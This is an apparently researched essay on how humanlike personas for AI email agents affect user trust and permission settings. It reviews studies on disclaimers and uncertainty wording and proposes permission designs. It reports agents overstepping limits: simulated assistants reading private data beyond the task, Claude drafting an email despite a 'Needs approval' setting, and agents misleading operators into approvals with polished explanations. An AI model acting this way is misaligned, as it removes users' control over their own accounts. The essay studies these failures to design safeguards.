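The main outcome would be the settings people chose for reading, drafting, sending and deleting. Participants could choose from the four answers that Wu and colleagues offered, which separate a lasting permission from one that the user reconsiders each time. They could then supervise a simulated day like the one in Yan's study, where an agent took 18 actions and 7 went beyond what the user had asked. That would show whether people who met Mia checked less or were slower to withdraw access.

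The researchers would also need to ask people how much agency and experience they saw in the agent and how often they thought it made mistakes. Asking first might prompt people to think about minds, while asking afterwards lets them justify what they have already done, so the researchers could ask some people before and others after, as Colombatto and colleagues did. It would also help if the agent itself asked for access in some groups and people used an ordinary settings page in others, since politeness could affect people's choices only when the agent asks.

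Some participants should see the agent's error record and others only a sample of its work, which is closer to what real users get. A sample of 50 actions would contain no errors about 60% of the time for the better agent and 13% of the time for the worse one, so participants' impressions of the agent could still influence their decisions. The researchers would need roughly 390 people per persona in each comparison to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who let the agent send.

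They would have to report the results separately for each error rate, because an average across all users would show only that the persona had increased access. If Mia's persona persuaded an extra tenth of users to let the agent send replies, then using the earlier example's figures, those with the 4% agent would lose $2.00 per reply and those with the 1% agent would gain $1.00.

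## Can presenting the agent differently correct misplaced trust?

Presenting an agent differently can correct misplaced trust only to a limited extent. A designer can make an agent seem less human by changing its name, voice or wording, but users who misjudge how often it makes mistakes need better information about those mistakes, which most such changes don't provide. In the experiments so far, the changes that made the most difference either gave people new information about the system or made them rely less on a system that was often wrong. The experiments measured how humanlike the system seemed, how much people trusted it, whether they followed its answers or how much it changed their opinions, but none measured what permissions people gave it.

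### A voice and the word "I"

Dropping the word "I" is one of the easiest changes a designer can make, but it had very little effect in a large experiment. *Believing Anthropomorphism* reports the experiment, in which 2,165 US adults put prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Its answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and about half the participants also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Participants rated how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and humanlike the system was.

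The voice raised ratings of humanlikeness by about 0.7 points on a scale that runs up to 25. It also raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 20% on average, ranging from roughly 10% for medication to 30% for health. The word "I" had no overall effect on either rating. Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system or how willing they generally were to check its answers.

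On two topics, "I" did seem to affect people's judgments, making answers about medication seem slightly more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers slightly less accurate and riskier. Each effect changed the odds by about a tenth. The researchers speculate that "I" made detailed drug information sound as if it came from an expert and made career advice sound like an opinion.

These topic effects are fragile. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, analysed 1,485 of the same participants again, using a model that also allowed for differences between individual questions. They reported no effect of "I" on perceived accuracy for any topic, while the effect of the voice remained. (Google's abstract of the work, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism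 and trust calibration for large language models*, gives the number of participants as 1,530.)

The new analysis mainly compared four generations. The voice made the system seem slightly more humanlike to all of them, by about 0.5 points out of 25. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, and the oldest, aged 58 to 77, differed by about 1.6 points, roughly three times the effect of the voice. The youngest group found the system least humanlike and also trusted it less. But the oldest group, who found it more humanlike than average, rated its answers as less accurate than average.

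Willingness to check depended mostly on the topic. People were most likely to say they would check answers about medication, especially older people, who were less likely than younger people to say they would check answers about cooking. Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed this sensible pattern.

The experiment was a weak test of the word "I", because it appeared only in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and may have stopped noticing. Mia might use it in every sentence. All the answers were also accurate, so the study can't show whether a voice leads people to accept wrong answers.

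### Reminding people that it is a machine

If people see too much mind in an AI agent, an obvious remedy is to remind them that it is a program. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such reminders in July 2026 with 1,500 UK adults. Each person discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw both, plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

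People's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label also barely changed how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

In the label-only group, 97.8% of people remembered the label, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group with no label, at least 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People who read the instructions, by contrast, learned something new, and they argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the instructions had this effect, and they expect the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

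Prior knowledge may also explain why the machine video that Chen and colleagues tested didn't lower perceived mind. A reminder can only correct a belief that someone holds, and few users believe their email assistant is a person. If Mia's user trusts its judgement too much, a banner reading "Mia is an AI" wouldn't correct that, but a notice that Mia sent four of its last 100 messages to the wrong person would address it directly. This is an extrapolation, though, because the experiment measured changes in political opinion, not how much people trusted an agent to do a job.

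European law requires roughly the kind of notice that made no difference. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. It doesn't prescribe a design for the notice or limit what the AI may do. An agent that identifies itself as an AI meets this requirement whether it can only read a user's email or can also delete it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how. Those rules don't cover AI chatbots, and extending them would give users more information about an agent's purpose without restricting its access.

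### Admitting doubt

Wording affected behaviour more clearly when the system admitted that it might be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which answered half of the questions correctly. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

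| | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but..." | "There is uncertainty, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Found the system humanlike (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | – |

Only doubt expressed in the first person reliably reduced people's agreement with the system and improved their answers, compared with no expression of doubt. It also made them less keen to use the system, but didn't change how trustworthy they said it was. It didn't make the system seem more human either, though the researchers had thought it might. The wording therefore changed people's reliance on the system without changing how much of a mind they perceived in it.

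The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which ones were wrong. People did better because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time. People who had no AI did about as well, and 93% of them searched the internet for themselves, compared with 19% of people whose AI expressed no doubt. If an agent that is right 98% of the time expressed doubt at random, its users would waste time checking good work.

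The impersonal version may also have made people more likely to agree with answers that expressed no doubt. People in that group agreed with 70.9% of the doubtful answers and 84.7% of the others. The second figure is higher than the 80.9% in the group that saw no doubt at all, though the researchers didn't test that difference. If the difference is real, people took the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer was right, when it meant nothing. If Mia marked some drafts as uncertain, Mia's user might make the same mistake and stop reading the rest.

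Other ways of showing doubt have had mixed results, and some backfired. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty at several levels of detail. Marking it on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates, made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them spot its errors. Marking it on relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the markings in place of checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain tokens, and advice that only implied the answer in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

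Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems…" but warns, seemingly with good reason, that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Designers may therefore do more to correct misplaced trust by showing a record of an agent's past errors than by adjusting its tone.

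### Explanations

Explanations may not correct misplaced trust, because people often treat the existence of an explanation as a reason to agree instead of checking it for flaws. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, in which explanations increased reliance without helping people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

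In another experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations made no difference. About 200 people got advice from an AI with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. In all three groups, people's confidence in their own decisions averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7, and they reported relying on the AI about equally.

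These studies gave explanations to some people and not to others, rather than letting users ask for them. An explanation on request wouldn't add to the text that a busy user skips, and it would arrive when the user had a question. But people have to feel some doubt before they ask. In Hüholt's experiments, people who agreed with the AI asked for explanations less often, and a user who trusts Mia too much probably wouldn't ask.

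The most useful explanation an agent can give is one the user can check against something else. "I deleted these 40 messages because they were newsletters" sounds reasonable, but if Mia also lists the senders, the user can see at a glance that one of them is the tax office.

### Making text less humanlike

Designers can make an agent's text seem less humanlike in many ways, but most of these have little evidence behind them. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) compiled the fullest list in *Dehumanizing Machines*. They reviewed 20 papers and then showed 350 people a total of 700 exchanges between users and language models. Each participant looked at four exchanges, said what seemed humanlike about each response and rewrote it to seem less so. Two participants saw each response, and in about 80% of cases at least one of them found something humanlike in it.

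The table shows the impressions people reported and one way of countering each.

| What the text suggested | Share of responses | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings or opinions | 46% | Remove "I hope you have a great time" |
| Social skills | 42% | Remove "That's great!" |
| Cognitive abilities | 40% | Remove "I understand the problem" |
| A sense of self | 38% | Replace "I am Claude" with "This is an AI language model" |
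| Physical actions | 18% | Replace a claim to have voted with "AI systems cannot vote" |

Cheng and colleagues sorted the edits into 28 types, 13 of which came only from the participants. Only five of the 11 papers that had proposed changes to a system's output had tested whether the changes made it seem less humanlike. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this either, since nobody rated the rewritten responses or decided whether to rely on them.

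Some edits meant to make text seem less human would probably fail. One participant changed "I was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012" to describe a "young AI", which still implies a childhood. Some participants removed expressions of uncertainty because doubt seems human, while others added them so that the text wouldn't seem to hold opinions. A single phrase can also create several impressions, so removing it in an experiment wouldn't show which of them had mattered. "I'm sorry", for example, suggests emotion, concern for the user and a sense of self.

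Designers can also change the metaphor an interface uses, not just its wording. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that humanlike interfaces leave users with little awareness of the larger system of people and technology behind a language model, and proposes a wider range of metaphors. For instance, an email agent could look like a set of sorting rules rather than a chatty colleague. That might affect permissions more than removing the word "I" would, because users are prompted to specify what a rule applies to. But a new metaphor can also mislead, as the "AI employee" label did for some managers, and an agent that improvises doesn't really behave like a set of rules.

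### Removing the warmth but not the competence

An agent's most obviously humanlike features are its claims to have feelings, and removing them is easy to justify when they are false. But removing them may do little to correct misplaced trust if trust depends mainly on how competent the agent seems.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined these qualities separately across more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy, meaning an apparent grasp of what the user thinks and feels, predicted both how humanlike people found a model and how much they trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness. A designer who monitored only how human an agent seemed could therefore miss trust that comes from its apparent competence.

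A voice may also affect trust partly by making the system seem more competent. Cohn and colleagues analyzed the five items in their humanlikeness scale separately and found that the voice raised ratings of how competent and how humanlike the system seemed, but not how conscious. The evidence for both increases was modest, and neither remained statistically significant in a smaller analysis that adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

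*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) reviews a finding that people see voice assistants with humanlike fluency as more intelligent and competent, and are therefore more likely to entrust them with additional tasks. Fluency is much harder to remove than a name or a joke, since few people would choose an assistant that wrote badly.

Some of the edits that Cheng and colleagues collected could make misplaced trust worse. One participant took a response that named three dog breeds, each with a "maybe" or "probably", and replaced it with a flat statement that all three are popular pets. The new version sounds less like a person and more like an authority, although the underlying model is no more accurate. Participants also saw typing errors as human and corrected them. People already think a "computer algorithm" is surer of its answers than a person is, so editing out an agent's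 warmth and hesitation might make people trust it more.

Making an agent less warm would presumably reduce people's attachment to it more than it would change what they let it do. In the closest test of this, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer relationship with its users. Over several weeks, this raised people's sense that the AI understood them by 10.3 percentage points. Their reliance on it, which included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, rose by only 2.7 points, and their comfort with sharing personal information by 2.5. Having emotional conversations with the AI, rather than other kinds, was associated with a larger increase in reliance (8.6 points).

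A plainer manner could still help even if it doesn't change how much people trust an agent. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth makes them less accurate. If that holds, an agent trained without it would deserve more of the trust people already place in it.

### Reasons to keep a humanlike agent

Humanlike design also has advantages. Xiao, Ng and colleagues argue in *Humanizing Machines* (2025) that it makes systems more intuitive and engaging, and that researchers concentrate on its risks while giving designers little practical guidance. They recommend that designers adjust humanlike features to suit a purpose instead of treating them only as a hazard. Many of the people who edited responses for Cheng and colleagues found humanlike text more natural, easier to deal with and more entertaining, though many worried that it could deceive or manipulate people.

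Ease of use affects safety as well as enjoyment. Someone who can say "leave anything from my lawyer alone" may give Mia better limits than someone who has to find the right menu. A user who finds the assistant pleasant may also ask more questions about what it has done, much as people in the six-country experiment sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot.

However, users can become too attached to an engaging agent. Akbulut and colleagues describe users who felt so attached to their voice assistants that they were reluctant to replace them with equally capable ones. Such attachment could also make people slower to disconnect an unreliable agent.

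A persona could also help people predict what an agent will do. If people anthropomorphise partly to predict behaviour, as Epley and colleagues proposed, a stable character gives them a basis for doing so. A user who finds Mia cautious will expect it to ask before deleting anything, and will notice when it doesn't. A list of settings would describe the agent's behaviour more precisely, but it is harder to remember.

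A persona helps correct misplaced trust only if it matches the agent's behaviour. A few sentences of instructions can make an agent sound cautious, but they don't guarantee that it will act cautiously. If a mail assistant called Mia says "I always double-check" but sends messages without checking them, users would predict its behaviour better without the persona. A designer could test for this by showing people a week of Mia's messages, asking them to predict what it would do in new situations, and comparing their predictions with what it does. If people who know Mia predict its mistakes no better than people who use the same assistant without a persona, the persona may still make the product more pleasant, but it doesn't help them decide whether to let the assistant delete their email.

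## Which permission interfaces hold up when trust is misplaced?

Even if changing an agent's name or wording rarely corrects misplaced trust, designers can still limit the damage. Limits seem to hold up best when software enforces them without asking the user again. Approval prompts are weaker because a user who trusts an agent too much when choosing its settings can also trust it too much when it asks for approval. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people could set firm limits in advance but mostly chose to be asked later.

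### Rules that put off the decision

In August 2026, Yan had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. The second group had a language model that let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

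| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests to overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. In the adjusted analysis, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than people with automated review, though the 14.5-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with its own rules, which weakens the randomisation, but the differences were slightly larger among the 94 people recruited before that.

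Most of the rules postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The assistant tried twice to read private information that it didn't need for anything the user had asked for. Choosing "never" would have blocked both attempts without hindering the task. Ten of the 35 people chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". As a result, 36 of the 70 attempts to read bank transactions or private messages succeeded.

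Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know what the assistant would try to do, but they didn't always stick to their earlier views. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain things on its own. In 56 cases, participants who had answered "never" for an action were later asked to approve it under an "ask" rule, and they approved it in 24.

It isn't clear why this group approved so many requests. People with "never" rules saw fewer requests, so more of the requests went to permissive people, but that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. People in all three groups said they felt in control, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that an interface protects anyone.

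Users may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rates would be 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern doesn't depend on it.

The automated reviewer did better than the people it consulted. It referred all seven overreaching actions to them, along with three that the task required, and they approved almost half of the overreaching ones. If the reviewer had refused all ten, it would have blocked all the overreach but left the user without a ride to the airport. Real overreach may also be harder to spot. Yan cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

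A rule also needs software that applies it correctly. Yan built a program in which a language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and sorts them by what they can do. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Passing uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted from 4% to 7%. The experiment avoided such errors by using labels Yan had checked beforehand.

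Yan told every participant to make decisions as if "supervising a new assistant". Participants may have given the software the benefit of the doubt because that wording invites people to think of it as a junior colleague. Since everyone read the same wording, we can't tell from the study whether people would block more overreach if the software were described as a mail program. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

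### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could ask less often if it could predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tests this using decisions from the 203 people who imagined training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data, and in five of them the assistant asked for data the task didn't need.

At least once, 97% of participants shared data that the task didn't need, even though the researchers had asked them about privacy at the start and warned them that the assistant might collect too much. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was needed, and more than a third of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Correcting users' beliefs about what an agent needs would therefore only partly solve the problem of oversharing.

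People's choices depended heavily on the subject of the request and the type of data involved. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% about finance. For travel planning, they chose it for 44% of requests involving the calendar and 18% involving cloud storage, where the assistant would find documents such as passport scans. Older people chose it less often, and people who were more familiar with AI chose it more often.

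The researchers then built a system to predict these choices by giving a language model the user's background and past decisions, plus suggestions based on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that users wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of what they were willing to share. If an agent made 20 data requests a day, with the same mix of requests that users would allow and refuse, the system would approve about one a day against the user's wishes.

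The system was more accurate when it predicted only the choices it was most confident about. It got 94.4% of those right, but they made up only about a quarter of the requests, and the user had to decide the rest. With no record of a user's past decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. Approving everything would have been right 69% of the time but would have given users no protection. A record of one to four past queries raised the system's accuracy to 77.7%.

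These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the researchers tested it only on requests that people had answered with "always" or "never". They left out requests where people wanted to be asked again, which are presumably harder to predict. Accuracy was also lower for some sensitive data. It was 59% for payment details, mostly because the system withheld details that people were willing to share.

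A more basic problem with using predictions to correct misplaced trust is that the system learns what people would allow, and these people allowed too much. If Mia's user habitually shares the whole address book with any app that requests it, a perfect predictor will do the same. Predictions can save a user time, but the agent's access needs separate limits.

### What existing agents let people control

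*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The products tended either to interrupt people constantly or to leave decisions to a model that users could barely see or control. The researchers tried the products themselves in early summer 2026 and did not test how other people used them. The products may have changed since.

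One of their examples resembles Mia's case. They connected Claude to a Gmail account and set the permission for creating drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who relied on that setting would have been wrong about what the software would do, even if they had judged Claude accurately.

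Withdrawing access was sometimes harder than granting it. Once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no permission settings for the remote browser that the agent controlled.

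Many of the proposed systems were better at enforcing limits, and twelve of the 21 enforced them through ordinary code or the user's own decisions rather than a model's judgement. But only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. A system without this option could enforce a user's mistaken choice perfectly and give them no way to correct it.

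### Checking partway through a task

When an agent does need to ask, the timing matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents that did tasks such as planning a trip. When a result looked wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first faulty step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step on.

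The researchers turned this into a model for deciding when the agent should stop for a check. If each step has probability *p* of being right, a run of *n* steps has probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup> of containing no errors. At 90% per step, ten steps all succeed only 35% of the time. The model compares the time a check takes with the time people can expect to spend finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

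Checking an agent's work partway through can reduce how much it has to redo. If an agent takes ten steps at 90% accuracy each and is checked only at the end, it has to redo about 4.1 steps on average, ignoring any new errors it makes while redoing them. Adding a check after step five reduces that to about 2.6.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person tried both checking on the model's schedule and checking only once at the end. The schedule reduced the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Tasks took about 29% less time with the schedule when the error came early and 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late.

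The study measured time and preference, so it is evidence about efficiency more than safety. The agent could also redo any step, whereas Mia can't redo an email that a client has already read. Almost every task contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one. The researchers suggest that future systems could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems. Mia would then always stop for a check before sending a contract, even if its past record made the check seem like a waste of time.

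### Five ways to limit the damage

The expected loss from an agent's errors depends on how many actions it takes, how often they are wrong, how many mistakes go unnoticed, and how much harm each one does. The user's opinion of the agent affects this loss only by changing how much access they give it and how closely they watch it. Permission interfaces can reduce the loss directly.

Suppose Mia's user believes Mia gets 1% of client replies wrong, when the real figure is 4%. Mia sends 20 replies a day for 60 working days, and each mistake costs $98. Its 48 mistakes would cost $4,704, before counting the time saved by the correct replies. The table shows what each kind of limit would do on its own, under illustrative assumptions.

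| Limit | Assumption | Cost of mistakes | User evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $4,704 | – |
| Narrow scope | Five replies a day, to colleagues only, with mistakes costing $8 | $96 | Broad rules tested, narrow ones not |
| Expiry | Access ends after 10 days | $784 | None |
| Preview | The user catches half the mistakes before sending | $2,352 | None |
| Undo | The user cancels a quarter of the bad replies in time | $3,528 | None |
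| Error record | The user sees the record after 100 replies and stops Mia sending | $392 | Indirect |

**Narrow scope** makes some mistakes impossible. If the software lets Mia write only to colleagues, Mia can't send a client the wrong price, even if the user would have approved the message. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also 11 actions the task required. Yan suggests narrower rules that would block less of the useful work, such as letting an agent write freely to one familiar recipient but not to new ones. But Yan cites simulations in which a rule that suited one case didn't fit a later one.

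**Expiry** limits how long a misjudgement can last. Mia's permission to send could end when a business trip does, even if the user forgets about it. The software needs to remove the permission everywhere, including in old sessions like those in Claude Cowork. If it prompts the user to renew, approval fatigue may turn a temporary permission into a permanent one. It would be safer for access to lapse unless the user renews it on the settings page.

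**Previews** show the user what an action will do before it happens. A useful preview would show that Mia is about to delete 412 messages, 31 of them from the user's lawyer. The software should generate the preview from the action itself, not from Mia's description, because an agent that has misunderstood a request will probably describe the action wrongly too. Yan proposes another preview for people setting an "ask" rule, which would show them what actions the rule would bring back to them and how often.

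Security specialists worry about the explanations agents give. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its widely used lists of software security risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation" in its top ten risks for AI agents. Its announcement describes cases in which "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions", but doesn't say how common they are.

Companies that build on the OWASP list give more specific advice. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, written for security training, recommends previews that can't change anything, closer oversight of riskier actions and no persuasive language. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* warns about sensitive actions that need no confirmation, such as an irreversible transfer triggered by a single prompt. The advice is sensible, but neither company supports it with a user study. Yan's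 results suggest that a confirmation step won't help much if people approve most of what they see.

**Undo** limits the harm from a mistake once someone notices it. Mia could hold each reply for ten minutes before sending it and move deleted messages to a recoverable bin. Yan proposes a similar countdown for reversible actions, which the user could cancel before it ends. A countdown helps only if the user is looking, and undo can't help with reading, since nobody can make an outsider forget a message that Mia has already passed on. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer which actions people can reverse. This would help users decide which actions to watch most closely.

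**An error record** limits the damage only if the user acts on it. Some evidence suggests that people respond to errors. In the data-sharing study, 25.6% of people never chose "always share" on questions where the assistant asked for unnecessary data, compared with 17.2% on the others. Part of that difference may be because there were only five such questions, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share". But more people also chose "never share" at least once on those questions, despite having fewer chances. People in the study saw individual mistakes, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a running total.

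Narrow scope and expiry dates rely on the user's good judgement only once, when someone chooses the settings, and a cautious default can reduce that reliance. Previews, undo and error records work only if the user keeps paying attention. A user charmed by Mia on the first day could choose the widest scope and no expiry date, so the default settings may matter as much as the options available.

### From reading to drafting to sending

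An interface can combine these limits by giving an agent more authority only as its measured record improves. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues compared this to managing a new employee, whose work they would check at each stage until it had been right "several times". For software, that is far too few checks, because an agent that gets 4% of replies wrong will still get five in a row right 82% of the time.

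The more a mistake costs, the longer the record needs to be. On the earlier figures, Mia does more harm than good with clients at an error rate above 2%. With colleagues, the threshold is 20% if a mistake costs only $8. An agent with a 2% error rate would have about a 5% chance of writing 150 drafts in a row without a serious mistake. For colleagues, 14 drafts in a row without one give similar assurance.

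| Stage | What Mia may do | Record needed to reach this stage | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read one folder | None | Can't write to anyone |
| 2 | Draft replies | 20 accurate summaries of messages | The user sends everything |
| 3 | Send to colleagues | 14 drafts to colleagues in a row with no serious mistake | Ten a day, each held for ten minutes |
| 4 | Send to clients | 150 drafts to clients in a row with no serious mistake | Access ends after 30 days or a software update |

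A short track record is enough for drafting, because the user still reads every message before sending it. Track records with colleagues and with clients have to stay separate, since Mia might write excellent notes to colleagues and still misquote prices to clients. Similarly, OpenClaw coped with Summer Yue's test inbox but not her real one.

If Mia writes 20 client drafts a day and its user catches every serious mistake, a version with a 1% error rate would need, on average, 18 working days to produce 150 clean drafts in a row, while a version with a 4% error rate would need more than two years. The rule would admit a reliable agent fairly quickly and keep an unreliable one out, whatever its name or manner.

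But the record includes only the errors the user catches. The managers that Wiles and colleagues tested caught roughly 40% of the planted errors. If Mia's user did no better, the 4% version would seem to have an error rate of 1.6%, and would get permission to write to clients after about 32 working days. A user who trusts Mia and skims its drafts would also miss errors, so misplaced trust could still lead the user to give Mia too much permission.

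The software could make the count depend less on the user's attention. It could compare each recipient and price with earlier invoices, count client messages that point out mistakes, or have a colleague review a random sample without knowing who wrote the drafts. Each method would miss some mistakes. For example, an automatic check can spot a wrong address more easily than it can spot a tactless sentence.

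Once Mia sends replies unreviewed, its record would also stop growing unless somebody kept checking them. The user could read one in five after it goes out, or four a day. If three or more replies in a batch of 50 checked ones contained serious mistakes, the software could return Mia to drafting. A version with a 1% error rate would have about a 1% chance of losing access in each batch, and a version with a 4% error rate about a 32% chance. Each batch would take two and a half weeks, so a bad version could go on making mistakes for a couple of months before it lost access, which is a good reason to keep the 30-day expiry.

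The request for more authority should appear on the settings page instead of coming from Mia, so that politeness doesn't affect the decision. Beside the request, the page should show that there were 150 client drafts, how many of those drafts someone checked, and that no serious mistakes were found.
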